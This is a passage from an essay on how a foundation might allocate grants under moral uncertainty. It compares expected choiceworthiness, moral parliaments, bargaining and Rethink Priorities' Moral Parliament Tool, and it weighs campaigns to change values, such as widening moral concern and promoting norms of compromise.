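In the foundation's original table, reflection has a median of 4.5 and the total-welfare campaign has a median of 4. If one percentage point of credence moved from the human-centred theory to the total-welfare theory, the medians would become 5 and 10, and the campaign would win even if it were a million times more harmful on the other two theories. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring every other theory once one theory has more than half the credence may be a serious drawback, and they suggest a moderate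 amount of trimming as a compromise.

### What it costs to reject long shots

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that every way of avoiding such results has serious drawbacks. They imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Then he offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

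In their terminology, someone who accepts every swap is reckless, because she gives up a certain good for a minuscule chance of a larger one. Someone who refuses at some point is timid, because no increase in the prize, however large, could persuade her to accept a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity has strange results, though it seems the natural choice. Suppose a person is timid because the value of extra life has an upper limit, and 10¹⁰ happy years would come very close to it. She must choose between two bets on a fair coin. On heads, the first gives her 10¹⁰ happy years and the second gives her 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives her an hour of misery and the second gives her an hour and one second. Her view implies that she should prefer the first bet, to avoid a 50% chance of one more second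 of misery.

An upper limit can also make a funder pay attention to remote possibilities. In another of their cases, a utopia's historians have good evidence that the past was excellent too, but they can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to fund a project that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

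Recklessness has its own problems. With a few modest assumptions, it implies that any chance of an infinite good is better than any finite good for certain. A civilisation that accepted this could spend nearly all its resources on research into infinite value instead of building a utopia, even as it became ever more certain that the research would fail. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends a principle that Beckstead and Thomas describe as nearly the same as recklessness.

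Their argument about moral doubt is especially awkward for MEC's defenders. Suppose that a person's preferences and each theory she takes seriously rank gambles by expected utility, and that she prefers one gamble to another whenever it is at least as good on all her theories and better on at least one. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. If any theory's utility function has no upper limit, neither does hers, so she must be reckless. The theorem doesn't depend on how the theories compare, so choosing a different common scale doesn't avoid this conclusion.

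Sometimes an improbable theory should decide. An investor in 1750 who is offered a profitable share in a slaving voyage should refuse it even if he has only 5 percent credence that enslaving people is a grave wrong, because the possible wrong is so large. A method that ignored the view because he found it improbable would be a bad one. Few people would object to letting the stakes decide in that case. People object when the credence is so small that nobody could tell it from one a thousand times smaller. MEC's recommendation is easier to trust when a funder can judge whether its credence is above the threshold at which the recommendation changes. The foundation may be able to tell whether its credence in the suffering-focused theory is above 1 percent, but probably not whether it is above one in ten billion.

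### Whether parliaments and bargaining escape

Baker mentions moral parliaments and My Favourite Theory as rivals that aren't fanatical, since neither responds to the overall size of a theory's scores. But this also means that neither can be used to identify an emergency by comparing stakes across theories. If the slaving voyage is the only motion before the investor's parliament, the 95 delegates for permissive theories can approve it however terrible it is.

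A parliament does better when it has many decisions to make. Suppose the majority party has 90 delegates, the minority has 10, and they disagree about every grant. All the grants matter equally to the majority, but on the minority's theory one matters a thousand times more than any other. The minority needs 41 more votes to win that grant, and it can offer its 10 votes on each of the other grants in return. Under Newberry and Ord's rules, delegates value each vote as a 1% chance of winning, so the majority gains from the trade if there are at least five other grants.

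A minority with one delegate out of a hundred would need 50 more votes and could offer only one on each other grant, so it would need at least 51 other grants to trade on. This seems a sensible limit on an improbable theory's influence. Its delegates can win the decision that matters most under the theory, but they have to give way on others, and the less credence the theory has, the more they must concede. Delegates for a theory on which every decision has equally enormous stakes gain nothing from such trading.

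Enormous scores don't give a theory extra influence in Nash bargaining either, but if bargaining starts from doing nothing, every theory gets a veto, which can be worse than fanaticism. If the foundation had 0.1 percent credence in a theory on which every project is slightly harmful, it would have to keep its money, even though the stakes on that theory were trivial. Starting from the lottery over the theories' favourite options removes this particular veto.

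Dividing the budget by credence limits an improbable theory to its small share of the money. This protects well against a theory whose stakes are only imagined to be enormous. If the stakes really are enormous, though, it leaves nearly all of the budget with representatives of other theories, who have no reason to help unless they get something in return.

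## What happens when the methods are run on the same list of projects

The foundation's table has only three theories and five options, and its numbers are invented. A fuller comparison needs a longer list of projects and a way to change only the method. In July 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how donors can do the most good, released software for this purpose called the Moral Parliament Tool. Users choose worldviews and projects, give each worldview a number of delegates that reflects their credence in it, and then try different ways of allocating a budget.

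### How the tool scores a project

In the tool, a worldview is a set of moral commitments plus an attitude to risk. Factual assumptions belong to the projects instead. A worldview's weights, from 0 for no importance to 1 for full importance, come under five headings:

- **Beneficiaries:** how much humans and different kinds of animals matter
- **Population:** how much it matters whether the beneficiaries are alive now, will exist soon or will exist later
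- **Type of effect:** how much creating good things matters compared with preventing bad ones
- **Type of value:** how much pleasure and pain, flourishing, and justice matter
- **Risk:** how cautious to be about projects that could fail or backfire

The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. It assigns value to justice but not to pleasure, and it is highly risk-averse.

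The 19 projects are hypothetical. Each has a scale, a breakdown of who and what benefits, and probabilities that it does nothing, backfires or does far better than expected. The scale is the value the project would probably create if it succeeded, as judged by someone who fully valued all its effects.

The tool scores a project by calculating the fraction of the project's benefits that a worldview counts under each heading, then multiplying these fractions together and by the scale. If 90 percent of a project's benefits go to humans and 10 percent to mammals and birds, a worldview with weights of 1 for humans and 0.5 for those animals counts 95 percent of the benefits under the heading for these weights. If it counts 40 percent under the population heading and everything under the others, the score before any adjustment for risk is 0.95 × 0.4 × the scale, or 0.38 times the scale.

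By default, the tool also assumes diminishing returns. The value of funding a project rises with the square root of the money, so a project needs four times as much money to do twice as much good. As a result, even My Favourite Theory usually funds several projects, though the less credible worldviews still don't affect the allocation.

### A parliament modelled on effective altruists

Rethink Priorities used the tool to model the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In a 2019 survey, about 67 percent of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12 percent with other forms of consequentialism, 8 percent with virtue ethics, 3.5 percent with deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences) and 9.5 percent with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism,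 which counts the relief of suffering but not the creation of pleasure.

Two-thirds of the model's delegates are therefore utilitarians of some kind, and a quarter of those are negative utilitarians. The largest groups represent two views that count present and future individuals equally but differ about the value of experiences other than pleasure and pain. Smaller groups represent consequentialists who focus on the near term, on people who already exist, or on avoiding risk. The remaining third of the delegates hold views further from utilitarianism. They include a large egalitarian group meant to represent people who care mainly about how humans treat animals.

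The survey is only a rough guide to this. Respondents chose the view they identified with most, so the results show how the movement is split among the views but not how unsure any member is.

The delegates considered nine projects. Three were about global health and development (tuberculosis treatment, cash transfers and the just treatment of humans), three about animals (legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare and making animals happier now), and three about global catastrophes (pandemics, AI and public awareness of existential threats).

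| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mostly projects on catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Spread very widely |
| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the moral marketplace |

In the moral marketplace, each worldview spends a share of the budget proportional to the credence in it, as in Lloyd's and Plant's proposals. MEC chose shrimp and AI because the stakes of each are very large under some of the worldviews.

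Some of the differences come from how Rethink Priorities implemented the methods. Delegates using ranked-choice voting compare single projects, so the whole budget goes to one of them. Under approval voting they compare ways of dividing the budget, so they can choose a mixture. Rethink Priorities report that the general patterns are the same without diminishing returns, but they don't report a ranked-choice vote on divided budgets.

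Nash bargaining closely matches the marketplace because, in the tool, each worldview spends its own share as it likes if they fail to agree, and any deal has to improve on that for everyone. Rethink Priorities explain that two worldviews with equal shares and different favourites will pool their money on a shared second choice only if it is more than half as good as each one's favourite. They found such deals fairly rare. If bargaining had started from doing nothing, the results could have been quite different, as they were for the foundation's opposed campaigns.

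The tool also leaves out deals that unfold over time. Delegates might lend each other money when one has an urgent project and the other can wait. They might also make bets. For example, delegates who expect rapid progress in AI could ask for more money now and promise to fund global health later if that progress doesn't happen. Rethink Priorities think bets could be among the most common bargains in practice, although bets of this kind require delegates with different factual beliefs.

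### Raising one project's scale tenfold

The Cassandra Fund is the project that raises public awareness of existential threats in order to get safety legislation passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of the shrimp welfare project, but it doesn't rank first under any worldview. It did poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting when every worldview was equally represented and only some of the projects were on the list.

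Rethink Priorities then multiplied the project's scale by ten. Many more worldviews favoured it after that, as did MEC and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still didn't. On a worldview that counts only people alive today, saving a longer or happier future is worth no more than before, so that worldview's delegates had no new reason to approve the project.

The Nash bargaining result changed because this test raised the scores of one project and left the others alone, which changed how each worldview rates that project relative to the alternatives. Any method that respects the worldviews' preferences has to take that into account. Multiplying all of a worldview's scores by the same number, by contrast, doesn't change the Nash solution.

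The uncertainty about this project's scale is much larger than a factor of ten, because the scale depends on how long humanity would survive, how good people's lives would be, and how much of that future should be credited to the project. Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly because they gave intuitive rankings within each worldview, so those rankings are not independent evidence about which causes are best. Donors also cannot use the runs to estimate what a real awareness campaign would achieve.

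The rankings depend heavily on facts that nobody has established. At a large enough scale, a project called Artists Without Borders comes first on almost every worldview, the exception being negative utilitarianism. The Cassandra Fund comes first on about half of the worldviews, even at a fairly modest scale, if it has no downside and a 10 percent chance of success. Rethink Priorities concludes that, for the worldviews popular among effective altruists, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones.

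### Recruiting people to a movement

The Cassandra Fund tries to change what people believe about danger more than what they value. In *Navigating donation dilemmas*, Clatterbuck (2025) announced a later version of the tool, which lets users enter their own worldviews and projects through a spreadsheet, and several ready-made parliaments. One of these parliaments divides money between ways of building the effective altruism movement, which comes closer to changing values.

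Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* describes four worldviews:

- **Mass Movement** wants many members across a range of causes and is neutral about risk.
- **AI Elites** wants fewer, highly committed members who work mainly on AI safety, and it tolerates risk.
- **Broad Elite** wants highly committed members working on many causes and is neutral about risk.
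- **Mainstream Philanthropy** wants the movement to appeal to ordinary donors and is averse to risk.

The delegates choose among AI safety videos, advertisements for a giving pledge, groups at elite universities, fellowships for people moving into AI safety, and work with the press. The projects are similar in scale but differ in their chances of failing, backfiring or succeeding spectacularly.

Rethink Priorities published no results for this parliament and doesn't endorse the model's conclusions. It lacks reliable data on how many people such projects attract or how far the recruits share the movement's values, and it calls the equal scales unrealistic. It offers the model as a template for people with better data.

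Even with good data, it would leave out the hardest part of the foundation's problem. The four worldviews differ on strategy, but none opposes the movement's growth. More generally, weights between 0 and 1 can reduce a benefit to zero but can't turn it into a loss. To enter the foundation's total-welfare campaign, a user would have to add the harm as a separate effect and give it weight under the human-centred worldview.

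### A campaign against child marriage

A moral parliament for health spending is more useful here because it includes a campaign to change laws that allow girls to marry young. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues compare this campaign with four other ways of improving maternal health. They give six worldviews equal representation and assume that all the projects have the same scale.

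Among the less familiar worldviews, the "social engineer" wants to reform health systems for the benefit of future societies, "rule of rescue" puts people in immediate danger first, and "capabilities" aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish. "Redress" tries to make up for past injustice in health care. Multiplying out the published weights gives these scores:

| Worldview | Child-marriage campaign | Girls' schooling | Family-planning education | Emergency obstetric care | Rural birth attendants |
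|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineer | 0.146 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Rule of rescue | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.106 |
| Capabilities | 0.743 | 0.626 | 0.328 | 0.301 | 0.233 |
| Utilitarian | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.265 | 0.710 | 0.639 |
| Libertarian | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.393 | 0.076 | 0.106 |
| Redress | 0.174 | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.094 |
| Average | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.195 | 0.254 | 0.203 |

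(The paper describes the headings as adding to a project's score. But multiplying them reproduces the choice it reports for MEC in another of its examples, and adding them doesn't.)

Without diminishing returns, MEC gives everything to emergency obstetric care, which has the highest average. The child-marriage campaign wins the Borda count with 14 points, against 13 each for obstetric care and family-planning education. In the moral marketplace, the campaign gets half the money, obstetric care a third and education a sixth. Ranked-choice voting ends in a tie, with three worldviews supporting the campaign and three supporting obstetric care. A funder could therefore give the campaign nothing, half her budget or all of it, depending only on which method she uses.

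Small changes to the inputs can also change the results. Under the redress worldview, the campaign only narrowly outscores girls' schooling, 0.174 to 0.172. If those two scores were swapped, the campaign would lose a third of its money in the marketplace, and the Borda count would end in a three-way tie. The campaign would win under MEC if its scale were about 27 percent larger than the others'.

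MEC's result also depends on a common scale that nobody has defended. The capabilities scores range over 0.51 and the redress scores over 0.08, so the capabilities delegates have more than six times as much influence on the average. The redress range is small because redress has partial weights under most headings, and multiplying several fractions produces a small number. Nobody has argued that more is at stake on the capabilities view. With range normalisation, which gives each worldview the same spread, the campaign and obstetric care almost tie, at 0.51 each.

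The example still differs considerably from a contested value change. The campaign aims to change a law, though that might well change attitudes too, and no worldview scores it below zero. Nobody in this parliament thinks traditional marriage customs are worth preserving. If delegates with that view were present, their negative scores would lower the campaign's average under MEC, and they could veto it in a bargain that started from doing nothing.

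With the same six worldviews, the methods also gave different results for COVID-19 projects. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that MEC gave all the money to research on a new vaccine, the Borda count chose outreach to increase the use of existing vaccines, and approval voting divided the money between the two. That division won even though only half of the delegates approved of it.

### What the designers couldn't agree on

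Rethink Priorities spent many hours discussing what numbers to enter for each worldview and project, and struggled to agree even though the tool was mainly for teaching. They often found several plausible ways to represent the same view. A foundation deciding on real grants would face the same disagreements with more at stake.

Deontology was especially hard to represent, as Kantian delegates were in Newberry and Ord's parliament. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that subtracting some utility from an act misrepresents a view that forbids the act absolutely. They think philosophers have made promising progress on expressing such rules numerically, but the tool doesn't yet use that work. This is a serious gap for value-shaping projects, because a deceptive campaign could score well in the tool on views that would forbid it.

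They suggest checking the model by asking bioethicists which policies follow from each worldview, to see how far their answers agree. They also suggest asking participants to rank the methods' recommendations without knowing which method produced each one, and to say which methods they find fair. The participants' answers would be useful to a health authority that needs the public to accept its decisions. They would be weaker evidence about what a single donor should do when she is unsure of her own values, since she could find a result acceptable only because it suits the theory she already prefers.

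More simulations won't settle the choice of method either, because each method follows correctly from its own assumptions. If two methods disagree, at least one must be wrong about what a morally uncertain person should do, but a donor can't tell which from the output. At most, she can see from it that a method has consequences she finds hard to accept. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that the choice of method may matter more than the choice of ethical theory, particularly for people who give low credence to each of many theories.

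### From a research tool to a fund

Rethink Priorities admitted in a proposal for further work, *Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, that the tool was too complex for many donors, and suggested a short quiz. In 2026 it released one, the Donor Compass, together with the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among funds working on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The default model has 14 worldviews and estimates each fund's effects over six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years from now, under eight attitudes to risk.

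Rethink Priorities kept the quiz simple by limiting the answers. One reader pointed out that the next option after "only humans matter" gives a shrimp 0.1 percent of a human's moral weight. Weighting animals by their number of neurons would give a shrimp about a millionth of a human's weight, and the quiz has no answer close to that. Rethink Priorities replied that the quiz is a simplification and that people with detailed views can use its advanced mode.

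Another reader asked whether the results change much if the period after 500 years gets some weight instead of none. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they can, because most of the expected value of preventing an existential catastrophe lies in the distant future. It added that some of the 14 worldviews give that period no weight, which limits its effect on the overall allocation. This provides more protection when the budget is divided between worldviews, which limits the influence of an enormous score, than under MEC, which doesn't limit it.

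## Which value changes score well on most theories and methods

The worldviews in Rethink Priorities' models often disagree about how much good a project does, but hardly ever about whether it does any. A contested value change is harder to rank, because winning people over to one side of a moral dispute does harm if the other side is right. Under MEC, its expected score has a simple form:

expected score = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

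Here *p* is the funder's combined credence in the theories on which the change is an improvement, *G* is the average gain on those theories, and *L* is the average loss on the others, both weighted by credence. For the foundation's total-welfare campaign, *p* is 0.5, *G* is 10 and *L* is 5.2, which gives the same 2.4 as before.

If the funder is evenly divided and the gain is as large as the loss, the two terms cancel, and the campaign is worth nothing however many people it converts. With equal stakes and 55 percent credence in her own side, the campaign is worth a tenth of what it would be if she were certain. In general, a campaign beats doing nothing only if *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 0.34 for the total-welfare campaign.

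*The Philosopher as Moral Activist* (2020) recommends that philosophers make a similar calculation when deciding whether to publish an idea that could do serious harm. They should weigh their credence in the idea against the consequences of publishing it, both if they are right and if they are wrong.

### The dispute over moral advocacy

In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) considers attempts to make people care more about animals, God, other people or their ancestors, in the hope that the change will last and affect how a future society uses its resources. He thinks success is far-fetched, but he mainly objects that success wouldn't be particularly desirable. According to Baumann's summary in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, the reasoning is that if one group spreads its values, others will spread opposing ones, and nothing changes overall.

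A character in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* gives the example of an American presidential election. If some altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage, and $20 million that could have healed the sick or fed the hungry is gone.

This cancelling happens between people, so it affects even a donor who is certain of her values. The cancelling in the formula happens within one funder's estimate and affects only funders who are uncertain. Two donors with opposed values are in the same position as the owners of Jane's budget, who disagreed over whether to fund fertility or contraception. Each does better by funding her own campaign, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they funded something they both valued. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The budget's owners could escape it by signing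 a contract, but two strangers may have no way to enforce an agreement.

Christiano, quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, says he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without a realistic hope that the other side would also cooperate. He starts from the case of a perfect copy of oneself, created seconds ago, and asks how long the copy would have to live independently before it made sense to betray it. Many decision theorists would reject that argument, since nothing a donor does now can cause a stranger to cooperate. His other, more practical reason is that altruists depend on the rest of the world to support their projects or at least put up with them, and people are more willing to do that for a cause they believe is good.

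Christiano was replying to an argument by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering on his website, Reducing Suffering. Tomasik's main example is a person who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Let *P* be the probability that humanity settles space, and suppose that *U* of the *N* people competing to shape the future want utilitronium. If each has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, and other futures are worth almost nothing to this person, the expected value of the future is proportional to:

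*P* × *U*/*N*

Raising *P* by 1 percent is then as good as raising *U* by 1 percent, so the person should work on whichever is cheaper to raise. Tomasik guesses that an organisation spending millions of dollars would be lucky to reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, but could plausibly increase the number of supporters by 1, 5 or 10 percent. The advantage of recruiting supporters shrinks as a value becomes popular. If 50 million people already supported utilitronium, 50,000 converts would increase their number by only 0.1 percent.

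His percentages are guesses. In a note at the top of the essay, he says he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, and that he finds Christiano's points about compromise more persuasive than he used to. He still thinks everyone should welcome attempts to help people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments, but he thinks purely self-promotional campaigns waste resources that could go to projects that benefit everyone.

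Tomasik's formula also leaves out moral doubt. If a neglected value costs a tenth as much to spread, a given budget produces ten times the gain if the value is right and ten times the loss if it is wrong. The expected score of the foundation's suffering-focused campaign would fall from −2.6 to −26. A lower cost is therefore a reason to choose between campaigns with positive expected scores, but it can't make a negative score positive. A value's rarity may also be a reason to doubt it. Someone who has thought about her values more carefully than 99.9 percent of humanity still has about eight million peers who have thought as carefully, and many of them disagree with her.

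Baumann argues that advocacy is not zero-sum. Altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare, and many people who disagree with a cause don't think its growth does much harm. He divides advocacy into two parts. One gives people arguments on both sides, which leads them towards what they would endorse on reflection. The other merely promotes the advocate's values, and only this part creates a problem of cooperation.

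Baumann also overstates the case when he claims that even pure promotion benefits people overall unless the value systems are completely opposed. Each campaign's scores on the three theories in the foundation's table do add up to 2, but a campaign that scored 10, −6 and −6 would total −2, even though the theories would not be exact opposites. A total of 2 is also a weak recommendation, because reflection's scores add up to 12. Baumann is only mildly optimistic about advocacy, and undecided about whether it does more good than trying to shape new technologies directly.

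The cancelling argument is weakest when the stakes are unequal. In the earlier example, a campaign for a norm against factory farming scored +150 if animal welfare counts fully and −50 if only human interests matter, so it beats doing nothing at any credence above 25 percent in the first view. A funder with 40 percent credence in that view thinks the campaign is probably a mistake, but its expected score is +30. Unequal stakes also make a wasteful contest less likely, because people who would lose 50 have less reason to fund a counter-campaign than people who would gain 150 have to fund the campaign.

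In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Forethought's sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a different reason not to concentrate on promoting one's own values. They imagine a person with a billionth of the world's power, in a world where almost nobody else would come to share her values even after careful thought. If she increased her power a hundredfold, the future would achieve only about a millionth of the value it would if she controlled everything. In a world where many people would converge on her values, the future might achieve a tenth of its potential without her help. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then do as much good, and they think a person could do better than that over a career. The comparison relies on rough guesses and treats value in the two worlds as equally important, but it shows that a funder can't conclude that promoting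 her values is the best use of her time just because they are rare.

### Four candidates

The foundation could set aside its three campaigns and look for changes that score well on more theories. The table gives four candidates. Reflection keeps its earlier scores, and the other candidates' scores are invented. The last column is the Borda score, weighted by credence.

| Candidate | Total-welfare (0.5) | Human-centred (0.4) | Suffering-focused (0.1) | Expected score | Borda |
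|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen moral concern to more beings | 9 | −1 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Support open moral reflection | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Promote norms of compromise | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Oppose outcomes nearly every theory condemns | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

MEC narrowly favours widening moral concern, and so does My Favourite Theory. Widening moral concern also wins in the moral parliament, with 50 votes. A lottery over the delegates' favourites is worth 6.8, 1.4 and 4.4 on the three theories, and no deal improves on that for every delegate. The Borda count favours reflection, and Nash bargaining that starts from doing nothing gives reflection the whole budget.

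If the foundation spends each theory's share of the money according to that theory, half goes to widening moral concern, 40 percent to reflection and 10 percent to opposing the condemned outcomes. The result is an improvement by the standards of all three theories, unlike when the foundation split its budget between the three opposed campaigns.

The methods disagree about which of the four candidates is best, but all except widening moral concern score above zero in every column. Any method that respects unanimous preferences will therefore rank those three above doing nothing, whatever the credences in the theories or the exchange rate between them.

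### Widening moral concern

Some of the beings that a society mistreats can't demand better treatment. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past moral progress owed much to groups that spoke up for themselves through persuasion, protest and strikes. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do any of this. Supporters of a wider moral circle add that self-interest already gives people a reason to prevent disasters to themselves, but not to protect the powerless. They also doubt that many people are as deeply attached to a narrow circle as they are to their religion or family.

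Baumann notes that stunning animals before slaughter and basic welfare laws prevent a large part of the suffering that factory farms would otherwise cause, even though most people care little about farmed animals. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a campaign doesn't need to convert the majority. However, the evidence that such a campaign would have a lasting effect is weak. Advocacy groups can try to measure whether people eat less meat, but that doesn't show whether those people will pass on a greater concern for animals to the next generation.

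The main objection to widening moral concern comes from human-centred views. Food may cost more, and if concern extended to very large numbers of small animals, their interests could eventually outweigh those of humans in public decisions. The human-centred score of −1 assumes a moderate change. Under MEC, widening moral concern ranks below reflection if that score is lower than −1.5, so a campaign for mammals and birds could rank first even though a campaign for insects would not.

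If the fallback is doing nothing, Nash bargainers would never fund widening moral concern alone, because the human-centred representative would refuse. Even without reflection on the list, they would give it only about 8 percent of the budget and spend the rest on norms of compromise. The foundation could try to address this objection by making the change less burdensome for humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention paying a retailer to discount alternatives to animal products. If such measures raised the human-centred score from −1 to +1 without affecting the other scores, widening moral concern would get over a quarter of the budget, even with reflection on the list.

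Some suffering-focused views also give reasons for doubt. Baumann notes that many animal-rights advocates support preserving wilderness, and suggests this may be a case of better values leading to worse actions. If most wild animals have lives full of suffering, people who come to care about animals might protect the conditions that cause it. The score of 5 assumes that the good effects are larger. A further danger is that caring about more beings gives other people new ways to make threats.

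### Norms of compromise, and what threats do to them

Norms of compromise encourage groups with different values to bargain instead of fighting over whose values prevail. *Convergence and Compromise* explains why the gains could be large. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a good society that filled the Milky Way, while a small group wanted as much total welfare as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the small group took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

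Groups can also gain by trading on a smaller scale. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Sometimes a single use of resources serves two moral views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. For example, hedonists care about bliss and other people may care mainly about wisdom, so they could build a society whose members have both. Both groups can then get much more of what they value than if they split the resources in half.

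Trade achieves less when moral views call for using the same resources for different purposes. Two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade is hardest when, on every view, more resources are always better but must be used in a different, exact way. Any galaxy used for one view is then lost to the others. This is why compromise scores lower than reflection in the table under the total-welfare theory, on which more resources are always better.

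These examples show that mutual gains are possible when people want different things, but whether people would achieve them is more speculative. Moorhouse and MacAskill write about a future with superintelligent AI, which they think could make contracts impossible to break and bargaining very easy. A foundation promoting compromise today can't count on either. Their rough guess about altruists' share of the bargaining power is that, if one person in a thousand had altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about 1 percent of the people whose demand for resources never levels off. They present no data for that figure.

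Some people, like the parliament's Kantian delegates, would also reject certain compromises on principle. A bargain protects only those represented in it, so farmers and shoppers could reach a compromise that suited them both and did nothing for chickens. Norms of compromise may therefore do more good in a society that has already widened its moral concern.

Threats are a greater danger. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. An ordinary trade leaves both parties better off by their own standards, but a threat can leave one worse off even if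 nobody carries it out.

The damage done by carrying out threats depends on how heavily bad things count. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which people spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out threats. If good and bad count equally, that future keeps at least 98 percent of its potential value. If bad things count a hundred times as heavily as good ones, its total value is 0.99 − 100 × 0.01, or −0.01, which is worse than a future with no value at all.

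The same reasoning applies to widening moral concern, because once more people care about animals, threatening to harm animals becomes a more effective way to coerce them. Suppose that on the suffering-focused theory a campaign to widen concern is worth 5 if nobody carries out such a threat, but creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster worth −600. Its expected score is then about −1. This result depends heavily on the probability of disaster, and nobody has a good estimate of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't looked into threats in much depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage people to make them.

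### Outcomes that nearly every theory condemns

Very different theories condemn some of the same outcomes, such as executed threats and cruelty for its own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most of the views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and conclude that people should try hard to prevent them, even if this requires some sacrifice.

Preventing human extinction is a less suitable goal, although many value systems agree that extinction would be terrible. Tomasik has mixed feelings about efforts to prevent it because he thinks settling space could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. Anti-natalists, who think it gravely wrong to create anyone, might also object. A campaign to reduce extinction risk could therefore score extremely well under MEC, yet opponents could still veto it in any bargain where the default is doing nothing.

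When nearly everyone already condemns something, persuading more people to oppose it achieves little. Tomasik's reasoning implies that a value with billions of supporters is a poor target for a campaign. The foundation would probably do more by helping to turn shared condemnation into laws and institutions that prevent the worst outcomes. That may be difficult for threats. Legal systems prohibit many kinds of extortion, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a system that reliably ruled out the most destructive threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

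Theories may also agree less than they seem to. People with very different theories agree that health is good, but partly because health helps with almost any goal. As societies gain more power to shape lives, a life designed for the greatest pleasure and a life designed to satisfy the most preferences might have less and less in common. Two groups could agree on many early improvements and then want opposite changes. Opposing widely condemned outcomes is safe for a morally uncertain funder because it ranks near the top on every theory, but that also limits how much good it can do according to theories with more ambitious aims.

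This candidate ranks low in the table mainly because it prevents relatively little harm for the money. If the foundation could prevent twice as much harm for the same money, the candidate's scores would be 6, 6 and 14, and MEC, the Borda count and Nash bargaining would all rank it first.

### Whether every theory gains from reflection

Reflection's scores are also assumptions, and the most doubtful is the 4 on the human-centred theory. If that score is *h*, reflection's expected score is 2.5 + 0.4*h* + 0.3, or 2.8 + 0.4*h*. On the foundation's original list, which includes the three contested campaigns, the total-welfare campaign scores 2.4, so under MEC reflection stays ahead only while *h* is above −1.

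The total-welfare score matters even more. If it fell from 5 to below 1, with the others unchanged, the total-welfare campaign would again come first. The suffering-focused score would have to fall below −17 to have the same effect, because that theory has only a tenth of the credence.

Bargaining is less tolerant of negative scores. When doing nothing is the disagreement point, the bargainers won't choose reflection alone if any theory gives it a negative score, but they can include it in a package that compensates that theory. If *h* were −0.5, the Nash solution would be to put about 78 percent of the budget into reflection and 22 percent into the human-centred campaign, and all three theories would gain.

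In the moral parliament, the human-centred delegates expect 0.6 from the lottery over favourites, so they would refuse to make reflection certain if *h* were below 0.6. They might accept a deal like the one the bargainers reached, with 78 votes for reflection and 22 for their own campaign. But because the option with the most votes actually wins, the foundation would fund only reflection, and the human-centred theory would get −0.5 instead of the compensation its delegates bargained for.

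These thresholds may be easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose reflection is worth +7 on the human-centred theory if people still value human relationships as the theory does afterwards, and −5 if they don't. The original score of 4 then corresponds to a 75 percent chance that they still do. Reflection stays ahead under MEC if that chance is above one in three, and its human-centred score is positive if the chance is above about 42 percent.

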